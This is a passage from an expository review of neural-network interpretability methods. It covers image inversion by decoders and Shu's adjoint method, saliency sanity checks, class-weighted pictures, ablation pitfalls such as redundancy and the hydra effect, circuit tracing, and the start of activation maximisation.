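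Inverting an adversarially trained classifier removes the hand-written prior by changing the network. A clear image obtained this way is better evidence about that classifier than one that relies on a strong prior, but it is not evidence about an ordinary classifier already in use. Shu included the approach as a baseline in the adjoint paper, where it scored 0.076 for structural similarity on ImageNet with ResNet50, almost the same as the 0.075 for search with hand-written rules. The comparison is hard to interpret because Shu describes the baseline as using a robust encoder but also states that every method inverted the same frozen encoder. It is therefore unclear whether the network had received the adversarial training that the approach relies on.

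Many representations can also lead back to one image. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the representations of 64 ImageNet photographs and inverted the noisy versions by search. They measured distance as one minus the correlation. In the lower layers of VGG19, an older classifier, representations up to 0.7 away from the original still gave images within 0.1 of the photograph. A distance of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.3, which requires independent noise with about ten times the variance of the signal. The lower layers of two other image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, showed similar tolerance. In language models, they could recover nearly all of the text from heavily disturbed lower layers of BERT, but not from those of GPT-2.

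Onoo and colleagues call the set of representations that lead back to an input its readout representation, and the greatest distance at which recovery still works its representation size. They attribute the tolerance to redundancy, and illustrate it with 100 artificial neurons that each respond most strongly to a different position along a line. The responses to all positions trace a curve in a 100-dimensional space. Random noise pushes a response off the curve, mostly in directions unrelated to position, so the nearest point on the curve is usually still close to the original.

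Some of the tolerance could come from the inversion method instead. For images, the researchers used Deep Image Prior, which searches over the weights of an untrained convolutional network whose output is the image. Such a network produces structured pictures much more readily than noise. But the pattern remained when they left out Deep Image Prior. When they removed the classifier and applied the same test directly to pixels, the tolerance was much smaller than in VGG19's middle layers. Most of the effect in those layers therefore seems to come from the network.

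Onoo and colleagues found that images of pure noise had a representation size of zero in every VGG19 layer, and they suggest that the size reflects how well a model has learned to handle an input. This result is less secure, because a search biased against noise will fail to return a noise image whatever the layer retained. They also found larger sizes for correctly classified photographs than for misclassified ones, but they compared only eight of each.

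A faithful inverse image therefore does not identify the exact state of the layer. Two representations with a correlation of 0.3 can both be inverted to images of the same wolf, while the rest of the classifier may give them different labels.

### What a decoder's training set adds

A decoder trained on squared error aims at the average of the training photographs that share a representation. With $p(x)$ for how often photograph $x$ occurs in the training set, that average is

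$$f(h)=\frac{\sum_{x:\,H(x)=h}p(x)\,x}{\sum_{x:\,H(x)=h}p(x)}$$

The network determines which photographs enter the sums, namely those with representation $h$, and the training set determines their weights.

Suppose that a layer has dropped colour, so that red and green stop signs share one representation. If 98 of every 100 stop signs in the decoder's training set are red, the decoder reconstructs every stop sign as almost pure red, including a green one. If half are green, it reconstructs every stop sign in a muddy mixture of the two colours, although the network and its representation of the sign are unchanged. Real decoders only approximate this average and have to generalise to representations that were not in their training data, but they also use that data to fill in what the layer has dropped.

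One check that follows from the formula is to train a second decoder on different photographs and compare the two decoders' images. This requires access only to the layer being inverted, and any differences come from the training set. Dosovitskiy and Brox's blue apple tests the same influence by changing the input instead, giving the decoder something its training set would not have predicted. For a diffusion model, the check would mean replacing the vast collection used to train the generator, which few researchers can do. Decoders that turn activations into text can also fill gaps from their training data.

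Shu ran a version of this check on source-grounded inversion, whose correction matrices also come from data. Shu fitted the matrices on one of three collections of photographs, then inverted photographs from another. On ResNet18, the average cosine between the inverse image and the photograph was 0.937 when the collections matched and 0.932 when they differed. On a Vision Transformer, it fell from 0.721 to 0.662. The calibration data thus had little influence on the ResNet18 images and a moderate influence on the Vision Transformer images.

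### When the photograph itself is an ingredient

Shu's method has another source of content, since it uses the derivatives of each layer at the photograph it is inverting. Once the photograph $x$ is fixed, each step of the reverse pass is linear, so the whole procedure amounts to

$$\hat{x}=M_x h,$$

where $h$ is the selected representation and $M_x$ is a matrix that depends on the photograph and on the fitted corrections. The picture $\hat{x}$ could owe its content to either factor.

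To separate the effect of the representation from that of the forward pass, Shu computed the representation of photograph A and sent it back through the forward pass of photograph B. On ResNet18, the resulting picture had a cosine similarity of 0.939 with B and 0.034 with A. Swapping the photographs gave 0.939 with A and 0.032 with B. Ordinary inversion, which takes both parts from the same photograph, scored 0.938. Using an unrelated image's representation therefore made no measurable difference to how much the picture resembled the photograph that supplied the forward pass.

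Further results on convolutional networks agree with this. For 128 pairs of photographs, A and B, Shu kept A's representation and moved the path from A to B in small steps. The inverse image's similarity to A fell from 0.940 to 0.002 while its similarity to B rose to 0.940, and the two were equal almost exactly halfway. On ResNet50, the inverse images had cosines of 0.928 to 0.945 with the photograph at all four depths tested. Decoders that receive only the representation lose detail as depth increases, so pictures that stay equally close to the photograph at every depth probably don't show what each layer retained. Adding noise a tenth the size of ResNet18's representation barely changed the picture, which had a cosine above 0.99999998 with the clean version. A map that passed the noise on in proportion would have given about 0.995.

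The transformers gave less uniform results. On Swin-T, swapped pictures still resembled the photograph that supplied the path, at about 0.55. On ViT-B/32, a Vision Transformer with 32-by-32-pixel patches, they resembled the source of the representation more than the source of the path (0.249 against 0.100). Both figures are far below the 0.692 for ordinary inversion, so on this network the picture needs both the representation and the path. In Shu's "source-shuffled" condition, the ViT-B/32 picture matched the new photograph at 0.692, the same score as ordinary inversion, so the condition probably replaced the representation along with the path. If so, it cannot show which of them matters.

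How the method learns its corrections helps explain the ResNet18 result. Shu fits them to reproduce the true activations at each boundary. At the last boundary, those activations are the pixels of the photograph, so the fitting rewards a method that returns the photograph.

Shu interprets the swap differently. When a network merges inputs, its representations do not determine which input produced them, and in Shu's view the photograph's path supplies the missing condition. Inversion is then meant to show what the feature extracted from this particular photograph, so the inverse image ought to change when the path changes. Shu therefore treats similarity to the photograph as a description of the result, not a test of its correctness. There is some support for this in the quarter of ConvNeXt's inversions of pet photographs that least resembled their originals. Shu checked the reconstructed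 intermediate states of these inversions against the network's derivatives, and the error was 0.443 with the derivatives of the right photograph and 0.636 with those of another.

This position is coherent if the method is meant to point at parts of a known photograph, as attribution does. But the picture is not evidence of what the layer retained, since earlier layers may have supplied the content through $M_x$. Finding out what the layer retained requires a method with no access to the photograph.

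Shu rejects the idea that the method simply copies its input, citing two controls. In one, an all-zero representation gave a blank picture on every network. This must happen whenever the corrections contain no constant term, even if the method does copy its input. For example, the matrix $M_x=xa^\top$, where $x$ is the photograph and $a$ is any fixed vector, turns a representation $h$ into the photograph multiplied by the number $a^\top h$. The picture is blank when $h$ is zero, and a perfect copy up to brightness whenever $a^\top h$ is positive.

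The channel control is more informative. Shu inverted three fixed channels separately and compared the pictures. The average cosine between two pictures was only 0.099 for Swin-T and 0.230 for ViT-B/32, but 0.497 for ResNet18. A method that only copied the photograph would have given a cosine of 1 or −1, so the choice of channel does affect the result. ResNet18, where the representation mattered least in the swap, also had the most similar channel pictures. A plausible reason is that inverting all the channels together reinforces what their pictures share and averages out the differences, leaving mostly the shared part.

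If so, the differences between channels matter most. In the adjoint paper, Shu found that the cosines between single-channel pictures of the same photograph all lay between 0.18 and 0.21. After subtracting the component that the pictures had in common, they ranged from −0.07 to 0.67, so the shared scene had hidden most of the distinctive structure.

A stricter test needs a part of the input that the feature cannot have used, so that anything appearing there must come from the method. Deep layers of an image network have no such region, but a text model like GPT-2 does. It reads from left to right, so its internal state at one token (a word or part of a word) can depend only on that token and those before it. Shu applied source-grounded inversion to every position in 24 passages of 16 tokens and measured how much of the result, by squared magnitude, fell on later tokens. The share was 43%,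 compared with zero for ordinary backpropagation and about 47% for a result spread evenly over all positions.

Shu treats this as a limit of the current corrections and bases the language results on the last token, which has nothing after it. The corrections work on frequencies across positions, and changing the strength of one frequency changes the values at every position. The image version also works on frequencies, though with a separate matrix for each, so it may spread content to parts of a picture where no one could detect it.

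This casts some doubt on Shu's results from inverting single patches of ViT-B/32. The share of the picture's magnitude inside the chosen patch was 0.417 at layer 2, 0.139 at layer 8 and 0.065 at layer 14, where an even spread over the 49 patches would give 0.020. Shu considers the trend consistent with the network mixing information between patches. Transformers do this, but the corrections may also account for some of the spread.

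### The "hallucination-free" guarantee

In the first version of the adjoint paper, Shu made a much stronger claim, calling the method "hallucination-free" and supporting the label with a theorem. According to the theorem, every edge or texture in the inverse image lies inside the receptive field of some active channel, or within one pixel of it. A channel's receptive field here is the set of pixels that affect at least one position where the channel is active. Shu concludes that the fitted parameters cannot add spatial structure of their own.

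The theorem restricts where structure can appear but not what it looks like. In deep layers it hardly restricts where, either. Each deep channel's picture shows most of the scene, so the active channels' receptive fields together must cover more or less the whole photograph. An invented ear or tree would therefore satisfy the theorem as well as a real one.

The formula for the correction raises a further doubt for channels with small receptive fields. At each stage, the method subtracts the signal's mean from every position, including positions where the signal was zero. This leaves a constant at those positions, which the next step multiplies by the network's derivatives at the photograph. The product generally has texture that comes from earlier layers' activity outside the region the channel used. The guarantee holds only if the learned offset cancels this constant exactly, yet Shu states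 that the guarantee does not depend on the values the offsets converge to.

One of Shu's own explanations is also hard to reconcile with the label. The trained decoder scored higher on the enlarged CIFAR-100 photographs, and Shu attributed this to the adjoint method recovering "sharp natural-image features inherent to pre-training", which those blurry photographs lack. Those features may well reveal something about the network. But a viewer who assumes the sharp detail was in the photograph will be wrong, and people usually want a method without hallucinations to prevent that mistake.

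Shu's later work draws weaker conclusions from the pictures. In the source-grounded paper, Shu notes that even if a method returns a blank for a zero feature, its corrections can still spread content across positions. The adjoint paper had claimed that classifiers work by "destructive interference", with channels cancelling out a shared background. Shu writes that the similar pictures in the later paper do not establish this without a dedicated experiment on cancellation. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu uses the pictures only to suggest hypotheses.

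### Scrambling the network

One blunt way to test whether a picture depends on what a network has learned is to destroy what it has learned and make the picture again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps are attribution pictures that mark the pixels with the most influence on an output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps as they went. In a separate test, they trained networks on photographs with shuffled labels. Maps made from plain gradients changed when the weights did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed when the upper layers became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which has no trained weights.

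Adebayo and colleagues also warned about methods that multiply the gradient by the input. The outline of the input shows through in the result even if the gradient is meaningless, so a viewer sees a crisp wolf and credits the network with finding it. The swap experiment shows a similar problem for source-grounded inversion on ResNet18, even though that method does not multiply by the pixels.

In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) inverted convolutional networks by optimisation and got better reconstructions from networks with random weights than from trained networks of the same design. So a sharp inverse image does not show that a network has learned anything. This fits with Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that most of the detail missing from AlexNet's last convolutional layer was lost because the network was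 trained as a classifier. Comparing the trained network's inverse image with one from an untrained copy is informative because any detail that only the untrained copy preserves was lost through training.

Shu fitted the correction matrices on one trained ResNet18 and applied them to another with the same design and different weights. The similarity between picture and photograph fell from 0.939 and 0.884 on the original network to 0.017 and −0.075 on the other. Shu concludes that the matrices capture the geometry of one particular network and do not act as a general image decoder. A randomisation test would instead scramble the network's weights and fit new matrices to the result. If those matrices produced an equally good wolf, the wolf would not depend on training. Shu's test cannot rule this out, because matrices fitted to one network would be expected to fail on another whether the picture's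 content came from training or from the method.

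## Does an inverse image show why the model decided as it did?

Even if an inversion method passed all of these checks, and its pictures showed exactly what a layer kept of a photograph, they would still leave out part of the decision. An inverse image depends on the layer it depicts and the layers before it, while the label also depends on every layer after it. In the margin defined earlier, $u^\top F(H(x))$, those later layers are $F$, which inversion never uses. Replacing $F$ with a different function might change the label, but it would not change the inverse image.

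### Two classifiers with the same picture

Imagine two wolf classifiers, A and B, that share every layer up to a certain point and differ after it. At that point, both hold the same three numbers for our photograph: shape = 1, colour = 1 and snow = 1. (A real layer holds thousands of numbers, which rarely match such convenient words.) The remaining layers compute the margin of "wolf" over "husky":

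$$m_A = 0.2\,\text{shape} + 1.5\,\text{snow} - 0.5$$

$$m_B = 1.5\,\text{shape} + 0.2\,\text{snow} - 0.5$$

Setting one number at a time to zero shows what each classifier relies on.

| Representation | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Shape set to 0 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Colour set to 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Snow set to 0 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

Both classifiers answer "wolf" with the same margin. Without the snow, A switches to "husky" and B does not. Neither uses colour at all.

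Inverting the shared layer gives the same image for both classifiers, a grey wolf in the snow. A viewer who concludes that the classifier used the snow is right about A but wrong about B, and cannot tell from the image which classifier it came from. A better inversion method would not help, because any method that works from the shared layers receives the same input for A and B. This includes Shu's source-grounded method, which uses the photograph's path through the network only up to the layer being inverted.

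A picture without snow doesn't show that the classifier ignored snow, because an earlier layer may have used it already. Suppose that an earlier layer adds the values for shape and snow and passes on only the sum, 2. The later layers can't tell how much of the sum came from snow, and a decoder would draw some average of the scenes that usually produce a 2, perhaps a wolf on bare ground. The margin would still fall if the snow were removed. A layer can also retain snow that the decision ignores, so the picture alone doesn't show whether the decision depended on snow.

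### What networks keep and don't use

Real networks may pose less of a problem for inversion than A and B do, because training a classifier tends to discard whatever the labels don't require. Most of what remains in the last few layers should therefore be information the classifier uses. Consistent with this, DETR's later layers lost unusual colours, and it was less sensitive to recolouring than the Vision Transformer, which kept them. But this is only a tendency, and two cases show that a lot of unused information can survive to the end of a network.

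AlexNet's last layer holds one score for each of 1,000 classes. Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded the scores for their red, green and blue apples into pictures in three ways, using all the scores, only the five largest, or all but the five largest, with the omitted scores set to zero. The quality of the picture depended little on the top five, which is evidence that the small values hold most of the information about the photograph.

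The margin, however, uses only the two largest scores. A decoder can therefore draw a recognisable picture almost entirely from 995 numbers that do not enter the margin. These numbers do affect the final probabilities, because the conversion divides by a total over all classes, but they cannot change which of the top two is larger. Dosovitskiy and Brox also concluded that colour can be very important for classification, but their evidence was the network's predictions for the three apples. The inverse images showed only that the colours had survived.

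The Vision Transformer is a more extreme case. Besides one token per patch, it has an extra token, usually called the class token, that gathers information from the patches through the layers. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token. On the 128 photographs used for the single-patch inversions of ViT-B/32, Shu also set the state of each patch to zero, reran the remaining layers and measured the margin, for a total of 25,088 removals across four depths. At the last layer, every removal left the margin unchanged. Shu's inversion method still produces an image from each of those patch states, although the classifier doesn't use them.

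Anyone who knows the architecture could have predicted this result, but the same thing can happen less visibly in the middle of any network, since the weights of later layers may ignore certain directions and no diagram of the architecture marks which. At layer 8, for example, some patches mattered a good deal. Shu scored each patch by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the margin, the simple attribution described earlier. Removing the highest-scoring patches lowered the margin by 0.373 more than removing random ones, with a 95% interval from 0.217 to 0.544. Even this score, which takes the later layers into account, was a rough guide. Its rank correlation with the measured drop was 0.354, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

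### Weighting the picture by the classifier

The natural repair is to bring the rest of the network into the picture. This is easiest after the last convolutional stage of a typical image classifier, where the rest of the network is very simple. It averages each channel over all positions, then computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the averages. In the adjoint paper, Shu combines the inverse images of single channels using these same weights:

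$$\hat{X}^{(c)} = \sum_i w_i^{(c)}\,\tilde{V}_i$$

Here $\tilde{V}_i$ is the inverse image of channel $i$, and $w_i^{(c)}$ is the classifier's weight on channel $i$ for label $c$. With these weights, A and B no longer produce the same picture. A's would be mostly snow and B's mostly wolf.

Shu then split the sum into channels with positive weights and channels with negative weights. Each part alone gave a picture of the whole scene, both animal and background, but their sum concentrated on the animal. To measure this, Shu computed the share of each picture's squared pixel values that fell inside a mask marking the animal, for bird and pet photographs and four convolutional networks. The share was similar for the positive and negative parts and substantially higher for the sum.

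Cancellation can produce this effect. Suppose one channel's picture shows the scene plus a bright muzzle and has weight +1, while another's shows only the scene and has weight −1. The sum is the muzzle alone. In general, if each picture is a multiple $C_i$ of a shared scene $B$ plus a remainder $\delta_i$, then

$$\hat{X}^{(c)} = B\sum_i w_i^{(c)}C_i + \sum_i w_i^{(c)}\delta_i,$$

and the scene disappears when the first sum is close to zero. This is what Shu meant by destructive interference. It did not appear in every network: on pet photographs with ViT-B/16, the full sum was no more concentrated on the animal than both of its parts.

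There is evidence that the weighted picture carries information about the decision. Shu used its brightness as a map of important pixels for ConvNeXt-Base and compared it with three established attribution methods. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in order of supposed importance, and a good map raises the label's score quickly. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order, and a good map lowers the score quickly. On bird photographs, the weighted picture scored 0.762 for insertion and 0.164 for deletion (where lower is better), against 0.628 and 0.409 for the best alternative. The bright regions therefore influenced the score more than the regions the other methods picked.

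Reading the picture as the model's reasons is still risky, partly because it mostly leaves out how strongly each channel fired. Shu's method standardises each channel's signal, which removes most of its strength, and the class-weighted sum doesn't restore it. But the classifier's score depends on weight times activation. A channel with weight 1.5 and activation 0.01 adds 0.015 to the score, and one with weight 0.5 and activation 2 adds 1.0, yet the first counts three times as much in the picture.

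The picture also uses the weights for only one label, so a muzzle that raises the "wolf" and "husky" scores equally would appear brightly even though it contributes nothing to the margin between them. Subtracting the husky weights from the wolf weights would fix this. The share inside the animal mask is also an odd measure for a method meant to expose bad reasons, because if a classifier relies on snow, its picture should highlight the snow and score badly. A better test would use a classifier trained to rely on the background and check whether the weighted picture shows this.

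Another experiment by Shu comes closer to testing the inverse images, because it used them to choose which channels to remove. Shu took one photograph of a Birman cat, computed the share of each channel's inverse image that fell on the tail, and ranked the channels by that share. Shu then used the ranking to remove channels for every Birman photograph in the test set. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the channels with the highest tail shares were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last, and 0.83 when the order was random.

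So the pictures from one photograph predicted which channels would matter for others. This is the best evidence in Shu's papers that inverse images carry information about decisions, but it covers only one breed, one reference photograph and one body part. Inversion also may not have been necessary, because a channel's activation map, which shows where in the photograph the channel fired, might have identified the same channels. Again, only removing the channels could establish their effect on the decision.

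### Putting an intervention beside the picture

In the source-grounded paper, Shu built "prediction-conditioned atlases", which pair inverse images with interventions. The atlases cover three networks trained to recognise bird species (ResNet18, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32) and 16 correctly classified photographs for each. At four depths in each network, Shu ranked the channels by activation times the gradient of the margin, took the top 1, 4, 8 and 16, and made an inverse image for each group. Separately, Shu replaced each group's activations with their averages over the calibration photographs and compared the fall in the margin with the fall for randomly chosen groups of channels, drawn 20 times.

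In all 48 settings (three networks, four depths and four group sizes), the top channels lowered the margin more than the random ones. The same was true in all 48 when the channels were set to zero instead of their averages. The effects were often large enough to change the label. Replacing 16 channels changed ResNet18's answer for 5 to 13 of the 16 photographs, depending on the depth, and ConvNeXt-B's for 2 to 12. Shu reports a similar pattern for GPT-2.

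These results are sound, but they are about attribution. Shu chose the channels by activation times gradient and measured their effect with a replacement inside the network. Neither step used the inverse images, so the count would still be 48 out of 48 without them. Shu states clearly that the method never feeds an inverse image back into the network and that causal claims rest only on the interventions. In the abstract, however, Shu goes further and claims that inversion reveals how evidence shapes decisions.

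The test was also fairly easy to pass. Shu ranked channels by their estimated effect on the margin, then checked that the top-ranked channels affected the margin more than random ones did. Where the rest of the network only averages and adds, as at the end of ResNet18, a channel's ranking score is exactly the change in the margin from setting that channel to zero, so the top-ranked channels are almost certain to beat random ones. In earlier layers the score is only an estimate and the test could fail, so the results there are more informative.

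The inverse image could add a name for what the channels detect. Removing these 16 channels shows only that they raised the margin by a certain amount. If their inverse image shows a red throat patch, a viewer will say that the throat patch raised the margin. That statement is much more useful, but it also claims that the channels respond to the throat patch, which the removal does not test. There is a particular reason to doubt this claim for ResNet18, because its inverse images mostly followed the photograph that supplied the forward pass, whichever representation Shu inverted. One could check the name by recolouring the throat in the photograph. If the channels stay just as active, the name is wrong, even though the measured effect on the margin is right.

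### Editing a feature and decoding the change

One way to tie the picture more closely to the intervention is to invert the representation before and after the edit and compare the two images. In the worked example, this means decoding (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). If the decoder is good enough, the snow disappears and the viewer can see what the edit removed. *FeatInv* made a similar comparison when it weakened groups of feature directions. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to sparse autoencoder features in a method called RecSAEI.

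They were addressing a weakness in the usual way of interpreting such features, which is to look at the photographs that activate them most. Two features can respond to nearly the same photographs, and to the same parts of them, but represent different things. One might represent the presence of a pattern, for example, and the other its density. In one case, the top photographs suggested that a feature represented pale tail feathers, but the birds also had prominent tails and some were in flight. When the researchers increased the feature and decoded the result, the tail turned whiter and nothing else notable changed.

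The edit itself is simple. If $h$ is the representation at one patch, $z_k$ the activation of feature $k$ and $w_k$ that feature's direction in the representation, then

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k.$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, and values above 1 amplify it. Gu and colleagues add the change to the original representation because a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, and its errors would otherwise appear in the image as if they were part of the edit. They edit only the patches where the feature is strongest, taking the fewest that account for 80% of its total activation, but at least four. They make the edit just before the encoder's last layer, and a separate pretrained decoder turns the output into an image.

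To test whether the decoded images help, the researchers sampled 1,000 features and found five pairs of photographs for each. The encoder represented the two photographs in a pair similarly overall, but the feature's activation differed strongly between them. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, then judged which photograph in each pair activated the feature more, given a written description of the feature, its top-activating photographs, low-activating photographs, the decoded edits, or some combination of these. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, on two sets of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. Guessing would score 50%.

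| Photographs and encoder | Written description | Top photographs | Top photographs and decoded edits | Top and low photographs | Top and low photographs and decoded edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
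| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding decoded edits to the top photographs raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points in seven of the eight rows, but for ImageNet with DINOv3 accuracy fell from 74.7% to 71.4%. When low-activating photographs were also present, the edits raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in the same number of rows and lowered it by 0.7 points for ImageNet with DINOv3. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are coarse, which makes the task easier without the edits. That might explain a small gain but not a loss, and the 3.3-point loss is larger than any of the gains. Perhaps the decoded images sometimes pointed the evaluator towards the wrong property.

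The low-activating photographs helped more than the edits did in every row, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and they are ordinary photographs that need no decoding. The decoded edits do seem to add a modest amount beyond them for fine distinctions between birds or cars. But the half-point gains could be due to chance, since the sampling error is about 0.65 points if each figure is based on 5,000 pairs.

These results concern the response claim, not a decision, because the evaluator predicted which photograph would activate a feature. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are encoders that supply features to other systems, and the benchmark had no classifier whose label the edit might have changed. The researchers also excluded any feature with more than 20% of its activation on the background, so the test probably would not have included a feature for snow behind a wolf.

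Gu and colleagues also checked how well the edits controlled the features. The measured response moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases for features of single patches, and in 87.0% for features of the class token, which they edited indirectly through combinations of patch features. So when an edit to a patch feature changes the picture, the feature itself has often not moved as intended.

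Still, with one extra step, the design could also test how the edit affects the decision. A researcher could feed the same edited representation to a decoder and to a classifier's remaining layers. The decoded pair of images would show what the edit changed, and the new margin would show how that affected the decision. In the worked example, the images would lose their snow for both classifiers, and the margins would be −0.3 for A and 1.0 for B.

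### What an intervention can miss

Since the causal part of every such explanation comes from the intervention, it inherits the intervention's weaknesses.

Removing a feature can put the network into a state that no photograph produces. Suppose a channel lies between 4 and 6 on every photograph, with an average of 5, and the margin is 0.4 times the channel minus 1.0. On our photograph the channel is 5.5 and the margin is 1.2. Setting the channel to zero lowers the margin to −1.0, which makes the channel look decisive. Setting it to the average lowers the margin only to 1.0. If the channel would have been 4.5 on the same photograph without snow, the snow added 0.4 to the margin, but the two replacements give drops of 2.2 and 0.2. Averages are usually safer, and Shu used them as the main protocol, but setting a group of 16 channels to their averages may also produce a combination that never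 occurs.

Large edits make this worse. Gu and colleagues compared their method of editing class-token features with a simpler one that pushes the patches directly along the gradient. With the simpler method, the decoded image collapsed and the target feature responded less once the push exceeded 1% of the size of the patch representations. Their own method, which combines sparse features, worked with pushes about twenty times larger, presumably because its directions stay closer to states the encoder normally produces.

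An edit can even create a dependence that was not there before, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains. Suppose a layer holds a number $c$, which is 1 when there is snow and 0 otherwise, and which no later layer reads. It also holds a number $d$, which is 0 on every photograph but which the later layers would multiply by 2 and add to the margin. A researcher looking for the "snow direction" tries an equal mixture of $c$ and $d$, and sets its value on a snow photograph to that of a photograph without snow. The state $(c, d)$ moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the margin falls by 1. The researcher concludes that the network was using this direction to represent snow. But the margin fell only because the edit changed $d$, which is otherwise always 0.

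Redundancy leads to the opposite mistake. Let two channels, $s_1$ and $s_2$, both equal 1 when there is snow, and let the margin be

$$0.2\,\text{shape} + 1.5\max(s_1, s_2) - 0.5.$$

Removing either channel alone leaves the margin at 1.2, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both lowers it to −0.3. Removing channels in groups reveals this only if the group includes both, and a ranking by gradients may leave out a backup channel that is not currently affecting the margin.

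Real networks have plenty of redundancy. Shu kept only 10% of the channels in the last layer of ConvNeXt-Base and trained a new linear classifier on them. Accuracy fell from 88.23% to 87.50% on CIFAR-100 and from 94.39% to 93.46% on pet breeds. With 2% of the channels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was still 82.20% when Shu chose them to overlap as little as possible and 80.72% when Shu chose them at random. Shu trained a new classifier each time, so the original one might not tolerate the same losses. But the results show that information about the label is spread over many channels, so by removing one channel, a researcher may learn little about whether the network uses the information in it.

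Sometimes the rest of the network changes in response to the removal. Many networks rescale a layer's values before passing them on. As a simplified version, suppose the layer in the worked example divides its three numbers by their average. This has no effect when all three equal 1. Removing the snow lowers the average to two thirds, which raises shape to 1.5 and B's margin from 1.2 to 1.75. Measured this way, the snow seems to have counted against "wolf" in B, although B gives it a positive weight.

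In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported a more striking kind of compensation in language models. When they removed one attention layer, a later layer could change its output and make up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and might be expected to encourage backup mechanisms. Because the effect of a removal is measured after any such repair, it can understate what the layer contributed in the intact model.

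A perfectly clean removal would still leave more than one explanation standing. Take a third classifier, C, with the margin

$$m_C = 0.2\,\text{shape} + 1.5\,\text{shape}\times\text{snow} - 0.5.$$

On our photograph, C gives 1.2, and without the snow it gives −0.3. A gives the same two values, so the experiment that separated A from B cannot separate A from C. Removing the shape instead does separate them, because A still has a margin of 1.0 while C has −0.5. A scores "wolf" above "husky" for any snowy scene, while C does so only when the scene contains an animal of the right shape. A developer would want to know which classifier they have, because different photographs fool each one. Here one more removal is enough to tell them apart, but 20 features can be removed in more than a million combinations, and real layers have thousands of features.

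Researchers who map whole chains of features, known as circuits, run into the same problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced which sparse autoencoder features in each layer of a Vision Transformer feed the important features in the next. It then replaced everything outside the circuit with typical values and measured how much of the label's score remained. Averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits scored 94.1% on this measure, compared with 30.2% for random ones.

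The researchers note that such a score measures only the final output, so it does not ensure that the circuit reflects the model's internal computation. They also removed the circuit's features at one layer and measured how far its features in later layers fell. They fell by 54.5%, against 35.6% for random circuits. The circuit could reproduce nearly all of the output, but about half of the activity in its later features did not depend on the earlier features it linked them to. On a measure of how much of the output a removal destroys, removing the traced circuit scored 99.6% and removing a random circuit scored 78.1%. A large drop after a removal is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the right parts.

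In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation that met the field's usual standards. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under interventions. They suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary, and that an explanation may be enough if people can use it to predict and change what the network does.

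## Do images optimised to excite a feature show how it behaves on ordinary inputs?

Removing a channel can show that it raised the margin for "wolf", but not what the channel responds to. Activation maximisation suggests an answer by making an image that excites the channel as strongly as possible. Unlike an inverse image, which depends on one photograph, this image shows an extreme of the channel's behaviour. Its value as evidence depends on how much a viewer can infer from that extreme about the channel's response to ordinary photographs.

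### Searching without a target

The search has nearly the same form as inversion by optimisation. With $a(x)$ for the feature's activation on image $x$, it looks for

$$x^\star=\arg\max_x\,\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big],$$

where $R$ is an image prior and $\lambda$ sets its weight. As in inversion, backpropagation changes the pixels step by step. But inversion succeeds when it matches the representation of a photograph, whereas activation maximisation has no target and pushes the activation as high as the prior allows.

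The researcher chooses what $a$ measures, which can be one neuron at one position, a whole channel, a direction, or a label's score. Optimising a label's score involves every layer of the network, unlike inverting an intermediate layer. But an image that maximises the "wolf" score may raise the "husky" score just as much, so it need not show what separates the two. Maximising the probability of "wolf" takes the other scores into account, but Olah and colleagues report in *Feature Visualization* that the easiest way to raise a label's probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely, and that optimising scores gave better-looking images.

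Without a prior, the search returns noise and fine, meaningless patterns. This seems to happen partly because many layers skip positions or keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. Backpropagation through such a layer produces a checkerboard pattern, which the search adds to the image. Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands the effect, but they relate it to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network err. The network responds strongly to these patterns, so the search hasn't failed, but the patterns don't occur in photographs.

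### Keeping the search close to photographs

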